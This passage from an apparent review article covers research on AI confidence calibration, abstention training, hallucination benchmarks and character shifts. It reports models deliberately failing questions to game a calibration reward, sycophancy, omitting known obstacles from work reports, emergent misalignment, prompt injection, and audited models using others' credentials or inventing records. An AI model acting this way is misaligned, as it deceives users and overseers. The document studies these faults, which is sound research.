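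ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 commercial models on 200 new multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing at random and always stating 25%. The test may flatter the better models, because a quarter of the questions are ones nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Recognising such a question is easier than telling which of two plausible dates is wrong.

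More recent models still give confident wrong answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had agents from six leading companies, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5, answer 41 questions from a folder of invented financial documents. When irrelevant files were mixed in, the agents were right 68% to 81% of the time, and Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. In a simpler test of reading charts, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged about 98% confidence, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Sánchez warns that some of the document results depend on how an automatic grader marked the answers.

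### What the wording reveals

Few people ask a chatbot to give its confidence as a percentage, so most see only its ordinary wording. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied the hedges that models use unprompted. They registered their hypotheses before scoring any responses, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in full and with a key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

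The sensible reply to the second version is to ask which chief is meant. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of incomplete questions and answered the rest. Their answers were wrong 39.1% of the time for complete questions and 52.0% of the time for incomplete ones.

Across both versions, the models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Because most answers of both kinds had no hedge, hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, but so were 40.2% of the unhedged ones. When the models were wrong, they hedged about as often on complete questions as on incomplete ones, where they had to guess what the question was about.

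These five were not frontier models, and the researchers switched reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The share of wrong answers that contained no hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. These figures also depend on what counts as a hedge, and the raters didn't count "likely" or "generally".

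Software can add the missing hedges after a model has written its reply. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a measure of the model's confidence, such as its output probabilities, and corrects it using answers already marked right or wrong. A language model then rewrites the reply with a phrase that expresses that level of confidence. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on five open models. However, the researchers used language models to judge how confident each phrase sounded, and people differ in how they read a phrase such as "I believe".

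### What each side can claim

Those who blame scoring can fairly claim that a useful signal often exists. In most of these studies, at least one measure separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and sometimes much better, so rewards for honest confidence would have a signal to build on. But the signal isn't strong in every model or on every subject. Gemma's was weak, and the signal that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia transferred poorly to some other tasks.

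Supporters of outside checks have a good case that the signal that a model is likely to be wrong doesn't reliably reach the user. A model's stated confidence changes with how the request is phrased and whose answer it appears to be, and the open models' hedges were almost useless for telling whether an answer was right. Models also repeated mistakes, which is another reason to check their answers against an outside source.

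None of these signals is perfect, so any threshold will let some errors through or block some right answers. People who think some false answers are unavoidable can point to this, but these studies don't show that the limit is permanent. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at judging their own answers.

None of these studies compared all four signals on the same answers from a frontier model. A test that could settle the matter would use a leading model with its normal reasoning switched on, and ordinary questions from many subjects, hard enough to produce at least 500 errors. With as many right answers, the test would estimate an AUROC of 0.8 to within about 3 points. The testers would record the output probabilities, activations, stated confidence and unprompted wording for every answer, then compare each signal's selective risk at the same coverage. For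 a closed model, they would need the developer's cooperation.

If the activations separated right answers from wrong ones well and the wording didn't, the developer could try to train the model to express what it already computes. If all four measures did badly, penalizing errors would mostly make the model answer less often, and users would have to rely on outside checks. The test would also count the wrong answers that look certain by all four measures, which no confidence threshold can catch.

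## What training a model to hold back achieves and costs

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because their scores reward guessing, but they didn't train the same model under two scoring rules to check. Other researchers have since done this, mostly with small open models. Some reward a model for honestly stating how confident it is in each answer, and others reward it for saying "I don't know" when it would otherwise make a mistake. Both changes can greatly reduce confident errors, but the models also give somewhat fewer right answers.

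### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q, from 0 to 1, with each answer. Ordinary training on questions with known answers pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a penalty when the confidence doesn't match the result:

reward = correctness − (correctness − q)²

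Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses 0.01.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating its true chance of being right. For example, a model that is 60% likely to be right averages 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.27 if it states 90%. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

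The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They trained another copy with the ordinary reward, then tested both on HotpotQA and six other question sets, from trivia to graduate-level science.

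| | Ordinary reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 37 points | 3 points |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other subjects: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other subjects: calibration error | 46 points | 21 points |
| Other subjects: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR made the model's stated confidence far better calibrated and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The confidence figures also distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably, which improved calibration alone would not guarantee. Instructions could not replace the reward. When the researchers told the ordinary copy to reason about its uncertainty before giving a figure, its calibration error fell only from 37 points to 34.

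The advantage was smaller in mathematics. RLCR reduced the calibration error from 26 points to 10 with almost no loss of accuracy, but so did a second model trained to judge the first one's answers. The second model was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. With this approach, though, a developer has to train and run two models.

When two answers are plausible, a model could also give both. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR so that a model lists several answers with a confidence for each. On a set of medical cases, the model's three diagnoses included an average of 0.77 correct ones, compared with 0.65 from asking a single-answer model three times. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

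### How a model can game a calibration reward

The reward for correctness is essential because, without it, training would favour an answer that is certain to be wrong over one that is probably right. Suppose the reward were only −(correctness − q)², where correctness is 1 or 0 and q is the model's stated confidence. A model that is 60% likely to be right, and says so, would score −0.24 on average. If it instead gave an answer that was certain to be wrong and stated 0% confidence, it would score 0, the highest score possible.

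In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on four sets of questions, rewarding it only for calibration. Its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four.

Adding a reward for correctness keeps a model from failing on purpose only if the reward is large enough compared with the penalty. Doubling the penalty in RLCR changes an honest model's expected reward to p − 2p(1 − p), where p is its probability of answering correctly. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better to fail such questions on purpose. The table shows the accuracy of Tan and colleagues' model on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

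| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Calibration only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about 15% of its right answers to easy questions and more than half of its right answers to hard ones, as the arithmetic would suggest. But the same reward hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, even the hard ones, so a model doesn't always exploit a reward that can be gamed.

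Tan and colleagues report that the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might consider this a sensible way to decline, but it is a fault if the developer wanted the model's best attempt along with an honest warning.

Developers can also choose whether a model should lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that can't be gamed but punish one more heavily than the other. In most of their tests, the models' confidence shifted in the intended direction.

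### Paying for "I don't know"

Stating a confidence level doesn't withhold any answers, so someone still has to decide which ones to show. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the model to make that decision, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

Training favours answers that score above the average for a group of answers to the same question. Suppose a group contains only wrong answers and refusals. An ordinary reward scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from the group. With the three-way reward, the refusals score above average and become more likely. If the group contains only right answers and refusals, the refusals score below average and become less likely. The model can therefore learn which questions to decline without anyone labelling them in advance.

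Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. The results below are for questions that came with retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The last two rows provide the comparison missing from Kalai and colleagues' work. The same model almost stopped declining questions when trained with the ordinary reward, but declined a quarter of them when trained with the three-way reward. This is good evidence that scoring can cause guessing, at least in a small model answering factual questions. Per hundred questions, the three-way reward led to 3.7 fewer right answers and about 20 fewer wrong ones than the ordinary reward. About a quarter of the answers the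 model still gave were wrong.

The models also learned to hold back when they had to answer from memory. Across four sets of questions without documents, Llama's right answers fell from 36.7% under the ordinary reward to 31.0% under the three-way reward, while its wrong answers fell from 63.3% to 20.5%. A Qwen model's wrong answers fell further, from 70.6% to 12.9%, but its right answers also fell by about a third.

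Increasing the reward for abstention gave diminishing returns. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut Llama's wrong answers on CRAG by another 3.6 points, but also cut its right answers by about 6.

### When training teaches a model to give up

A model trained this way can also learn to decline everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen when the reward is 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate amount, c, for a safe fallback such as declining to answer.

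Suppose c is 0.4 and the model succeeds at 20% of its attempts early in training. Declining earns a higher average reward than trying, so training makes the model decline more often. With practice it might have reached a success rate of 70%, but it soon makes too few attempts to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that as a model comes close to always doing one thing, the ordinary training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability that it does anything else. A model that declines 99.9% of the time therefore gets only a very weak signal to start trying again.

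They showed this with a small neural network that had to find its way through a maze. It could try for the goal, or take a clear passage to a safe square and collect the smaller reward. Under ordinary training, the network almost stopped using the safe square when c was 0.1. At every value they tested from 0.3 upwards, it always went to the safe square. At 0.2 it still reached the goal some of the time, but soon stopped improving.

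Their solution, GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with a different objective. If S is the probability of success and E the probability of an error, training maximises

(1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E)

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards avoiding errors by either succeeding or declining. The logarithms matter because log S falls without limit as S, the probability of success, approaches zero. In the simplest case, one adjustable number controls S. Raising that number slightly changes S at a rate of S(1 − S), but log S at a rate of 1 − S. If S is 0.1%, these rates are about 0.001 and 0.999. So a model that has nearly stopped trying still gets a strong push towards success, provided that at least one of its sampled attempts succeeds.

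This objective can favor different behavior from the reward it replaces. Suppose c is 0.8 and the model can reach at most a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. Under the three-way reward, the model should always decline, because 0.8 is more than 0.5. The logarithmic objective is highest when the model attempts the question 40% of the time. GracefulRL therefore allows some avoidable errors to lower the risk that the model will stop attempting questions altogether.

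Arora and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each model learned five levels of caution, with instructions ranging from "Be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". The researchers then tested the models on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

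The most cautious instruction reduced the larger model's errors from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model attempted every problem under the optimistic instruction, it solved about 21% of them, compared with about 18% under the cautious one, a loss of roughly one in seven right answers. Under the cautious instruction, it also declined nearly three-quarters of the problems, and about a third of the answers it gave were wrong. That is much better than being wrong four times out of five, but a user would still have to check the answers.

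Training a model to be cautious can also make it more successful. In the computer game Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, a model trained with no reward for a fallback won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With that reward, c, set at 0.5, training with GracefulRL raised wins to 77.4% and reduced mine hits to 6.0%. The researchers suggest that avoiding risky moves keeps the model in positions from which it can still win. With ordinary training and the same c, the model learned to always take the fallback and never won.

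These experiments used small models, and Arora and colleagues didn't test coding agents or other long tasks. Such tasks also need a definition of a safe fallback. Declining is an obvious choice for a mathematics problem, but an agent halfway through changing a database may have to undo its work as well as stop.

### Letting the user set the target

A fixed penalty gives a model one level of caution, but a dosage calculation calls for more caution than a pub quiz. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. With a target of 90%, the model should be right on at least 90% of the questions it answers rather than declines.

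An earlier attempt had failed because the model behaved the same way whatever the target. He and colleagues traced much of the problem to a routine training step that divides the scores in each group of answers by their standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong, they score +1 and −1 after this step, whether the original penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 9. The size of the penalty was supposed to teach the model what the target meant, but this step removed most of the difference between large and small penalties.

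He and colleagues left out that step and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets so that very large penalties would not make training unstable. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% now increased abstention from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

This result partly answers Moon's finding that small models largely ignore a threshold stated in the prompt. Small models can learn to respond to a threshold, but stating one does not guarantee that they will keep to it. The result is also some evidence against the claim in *Honesty over Accuracy* that one model lacks the capacity to follow every level of risk.

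### Transfer to new subjects

People can ask a chatbot about anything, so training has limited use if a model holds back only on familiar kinds of question. On new subjects, Damani and colleagues' model stayed better calibrated than the ordinary copy, but its calibration error was 21 points, seven times as high as on HotpotQA. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

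How a model learns to decline questions can affect how well it does so in a new subject. Wei and colleagues trained models on factual questions, then tested them on school mathematics. The three-way reward reduced Llama's wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7% and slightly increased its right ones. Another copy of Llama had learned by imitating examples that gave "I don't know" as the correct response to questions it had always got wrong. It declined 91.3% of the mathematics problems, most of which the original model could solve.

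GracefulRL transferred in the other direction, from mathematics to questions about history, medicine and other subjects, many of them unanswerable. Arora and colleagues measured its F1 score, which falls both when a model declines needlessly and when it answers a question it should have declined. With the most cautious instruction it scored 0.677, against 0.590 for a standard Qwen assistant of the same size. With a less cautious instruction it scored 0.472, so the benefit depended on asking for enough caution.

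Obscure facts were much harder. He and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model on questions from SimpleQA, where it was right only 8.3% of the time if it had to answer. Its accuracy fell short of targets from 0% to 90% by an average of 37 points, about the same as for a model with ordinary training. Withholding answers at random would have given nearly the same shortfall. The training therefore prevented errors by making the model decline more often, but hardly helped it choose which answers to withhold. On mathematics, the shortfall was close to zero.

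One likely reason is that a remembered fact, unlike a calculation, has little in it that a model can check. That would limit how much a better reward can help.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

Researchers can train two copies of a small model and compare them, but outsiders can't do this with Gemini or ChatGPT. The best public evidence about deployed models comes from Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test. The first version, described by Jackson and colleagues, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search or other tools, so the test measures how they behave when relying on memory alone.

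Besides accuracy, the test reports a net score from −100 to 100, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It also reports the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions.

This rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half the questions it didn't get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions it didn't get right gives the share of all questions it got wrong.

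At launch, Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 51% of questions on version 1 of the test correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and had a hallucination rate of about 51%. This rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right, so Argon gave wrong answers to 15% of the remaining 49%, or about 7% of all questions. Astra gave wrong answers to 51% of the remaining 37%, or about 19% of all questions. Reports of Astra's rate differ, but the version 1 leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues gives it a net score of 44, which fits 63% right minus 19% wrong.

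Argon's net score is also 44. For every hundred questions, Astra gave 12 more right answers than Argon and 12 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, neither model is better. If a wrong answer loses three times as many, Argon leads by about 30 points to 6. If wrong answers lose no points, Astra leads 63 to 51.

A company's own hallucination figure may measure something different from what AA-Omniscience measures. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Neither figure for Astra can be compared with its AA-Omniscience results.

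### Progress since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 soon afterwards, mainly because it gave more correct answers, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

The table compares models from the three companies on version 1. Some figures come from combining published accuracies, net scores and hallucination rates, so they may be off by a point or more. Selective risk excludes partly right answers.

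| Model | Tested | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 53% | 40% | 85% | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Autumn 2026 | 51% | 7% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Late 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Autumn 2026 | 63% | 19% | 51% | 23% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Late 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 26% |

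All three companies' newer models gave a smaller share of wrong answers, but for different reasons. Argon was right about as often as Gemini 3 Pro and wrong far less often, so most of the improvement came from declining to answer. Astra improved both by answering more questions correctly and by declining more of those it couldn't answer correctly.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 made fewer mistakes than the older Claude 4.1 Opus but had a higher hallucination rate. Fable attempted about nine in ten of the questions, while Opus attempted about two-thirds. Fable answered correctly far more often, but when it didn't, it was more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline. An answer from Fable was more likely to be right than one from Opus, though someone who looked only at the hallucination rate would conclude that Anthropic's models had become less reliable.

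A model of little use can also have a low hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on version 1, at 1%, but scored far below the top models on both accuracy and net score. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

In October 2026 the firm replaced the test with version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower without having got worse. Argon's hallucination rate is 4% on the new version, which can't be compared with its 15% on the old one.

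At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on version 1.1, at 54. That score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong. Per hundred questions, Carbon gave 9 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones than Fable, a better trade-off than Argon's against Astra on version 1.

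Argon held back even more than Carbon, but it wasn't among the top three, so its net score was no higher than 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, it can't have got much more than 48% of the questions right. Carbon would be the better choice for most purposes, because Argon would avoid only a few more errors per hundred questions while giving at least ten fewer right answers.

Other companies haven't matched Google's low hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, had a rate of 59%. That figure can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's earlier 51%, because the questions and effort settings differ.

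The scores don't show how each company rewarded its models for declining to answer, so they can't explain the difference. Google may have used something like a three-way reward, or the improvement may have come from other changes in training. Fable and Astra may have a good signal of when they are likely to be wrong but answer anyway, or they may lack one. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of a leading model with different rewards for declining, as Wei and colleagues did with Llama, and publish the results.

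## Can erratic behaviour be corrected?

A chatbot that has learnt when to say "I don't know" may still change its answer when someone repeats the question, partly by chance. It may also agree with whatever the user believes, because rewards for pleasing people can teach it to. A long conversation, a new line of instructions or a little extra training can make it start to behave like a different character. Developers have fixed several notorious cases within days, but usually only after they had released the chatbot to the public.

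### Different answers to the same question

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a chatbot usually picks the next word at random according to these probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. This makes its prose less repetitive, but it makes its answers vary. If a model gives "true" a probability of 70% and "false" 30%, asking the question ten times will produce the same answer every time in only about 3% of cases. If it gives "true" 99%, all ten answers will match in about 90% of cases.

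A team led by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University measured this variation in ChatGPT (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025, *Unstable Intelligence*). The team collected 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked the chatbot whether each was true or false. They asked each question ten times in identical words, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini a year later. The last row of the table comes from subtraction.

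| Result over ten attempts | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong every time | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

In 2025, ChatGPT still got more than a quarter of the hypotheses wrong at least once, and it got about half of those wrong every time. Mixed answers fell by a third in a year, but the share of hypotheses it always got wrong didn't fall.

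Neither model was strong. GPT-3.5 was already old in 2024, and GPT-5 mini is a small version of GPT-5, so the results are weak evidence about the best chatbots of late 2026. Newer models still have the problem, though, since Rabanser and colleagues found poor consistency in agents released as recently as mid-2026.

The study also shows that consistency can be of little value. GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time overall, but only 16.4% of the time on hypotheses that the original research did not support. Both figures can be correct only if the research supported at least 76% of the hypotheses. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have been perfectly consistent and right at least 76% of the time.

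Developers can remove most of the randomness by making a chatbot always choose the most likely word. A model that gives "true" a probability of 70% will then answer "true" every time, whether or not that is right, and rewording the question may still change its answer. Taking the majority answer from several samples has the same weakness.

A better approach is to train the model by reinforcement learning on questions with known solutions, which makes it more likely to answer correctly. If its success rate on a task rises from 70% to 99%, its score on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure rises from 0.16 to 0.96. Such training is harder to arrange for predictions and matters of judgment, where the developer may have no known answer to reward.

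### Rewards for pleasing people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning flattering and overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful, but people sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

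An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for its opinion of a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval carries 10% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, at 0.77 to 0.63. If it carries 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more likely.

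OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the thumbs-up signal to isolate that signal's effect.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to expose flattery, because it measured approval, and users tend to approve of a flattering model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

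OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night it was changing the chatbot's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Restoring an old model works well if the old model was acceptable, but the developer still has to work out how to use people's ratings without rewarding flattery. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process, and to let problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability block a launch. Before that, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases.

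Current models can still make things sound better than they are. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Like flattery, such a report leaves its reader more pleased than they should be.

### Changes of character

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and that it sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. One would expect this of a system trained to continue text, since a dramatic conversation makes a dramatic reply more likely. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, which prevented the long conversations in which this had happened but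 didn't change the model.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology, xAI blamed a change to the code around the model. The change had been active for 16 hours and included instructions to match the tone of users' posts and not to worry about offending people. These instructions led Grok to echo extremist posts. xAI removed them, and as with Sydney, the repair didn't require retraining.

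Extra training, even in one narrow skill, can alter a model's character more deeply. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with replies that contained undisclosed security flaws. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to coding, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost none. The researchers had selected those questions, so 20% isn't a rate to expect in ordinary use.

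In a control experiment, the training examples had the same kind of flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The broad change didn't appear, so the flawed code wasn't enough by itself to cause it. In the original experiment, the model seems to have learnt something about the sort of assistant that would secretly insert such code. OpenAI's goblins similarly spread from one style of reply to others, though they did much less harm.

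If a narrow lesson can affect so many kinds of answer, training may be changing something that those answers share. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for it in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. To study flattery, for example, they instructed a model to flatter and then to avoid flattery, and subtracted its average activations in the second case from those in the first, much as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma. This gives a direction, v, that leads from replies without the trait to replies with it. If h stands for the model's activations at some point in a conversation, then

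h · v / |v|

measures how far the model is leaning towards the trait. Replacing h with h − αv, where α sets the strength, pushes the model away from it.

The researchers found such directions for malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. The measurement just before a reply predicted fairly well how strongly the reply would show the trait, so developers could use it as a warning. It also tracked the changes caused by extra training. Pushing a finished model away from a trait weakened the trait, but could make the model worse at other tasks.

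A more counterintuitive method did less damage. The researchers pushed the model towards the unwanted trait while it trained on bad examples, then stopped when training ended. Because the push was already moving the model towards the trait, training did less to build the trait into the model itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reversed a change of character after it had happened. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they took models damaged by the kind of narrow training that Betley and colleagues had used, and restored their normal behaviour by training them on a few hundred harmless examples. However, a developer has to notice a bad trait before training it away, and has to be able to describe it before looking for its direction.

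### Training away known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 test repairs for ten faults, including flattery, deception, hallucination and concealed uncertainty. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They read earlier work, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, and used the scores to decide what to try next.

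The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model whose score rises from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which a poor result on one test lowers more than it would an ordinary average. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

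The best method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap. It addressed a weakness in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that is also relevant to flattery. When asked neutrally, Gemma would say that the capital of Australia is Canberra. But it might say Sydney if the user offered a $200 tip for a pleasing answer, or if a document in the conversation contained the same error. Because Gemma could already answer correctly, the agents could use its neutral answers as training examples.

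They also had to keep the model from learning to contradict everything, so they gave it pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and continue normally from the true one.

For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of them persisted when another AI system questioned the repaired models in open-ended conversations. The methods also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, although those researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

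The agents had less success with flattery than with deception, closing 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs with the normal set-up. The model and tests were different, so this doesn't prove that flattery is always harder to remove. When the researchers required the agents to find more original methods, the winner did better on the flattery tests but was only slightly better than the unrepaired model in open-ended conversation, which gives some reason for caution.

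Using several tests was essential. A group of agents that worked on a single test for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same fault, the repaired model's gap widened by 11.9% on one and narrowed by only 2.0% on the other.

The repairs also lowered the models' scores for following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. A repaired model might therefore answer more honestly but keep to a word limit less often.

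Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of Anthropic's usual training for good behaviour. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to raise this version's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is the study's best evidence that such repairs can work on larger models, but it covers only those faults, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvements would last through long training for other purposes.

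They also warn that fixing one fault can make another worse. They cite research by Africa and Mani on consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way in different circumstances. This training can strengthen a bad tendency the model already has.

### Tests before release

Someone has to find a fault before it can be corrected. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways of looking for faults: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to make a model misbehave. Fixed tests are good for comparing one model with the next, while audits can find faults that nobody thought to test for. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that had invented records without telling the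 user.

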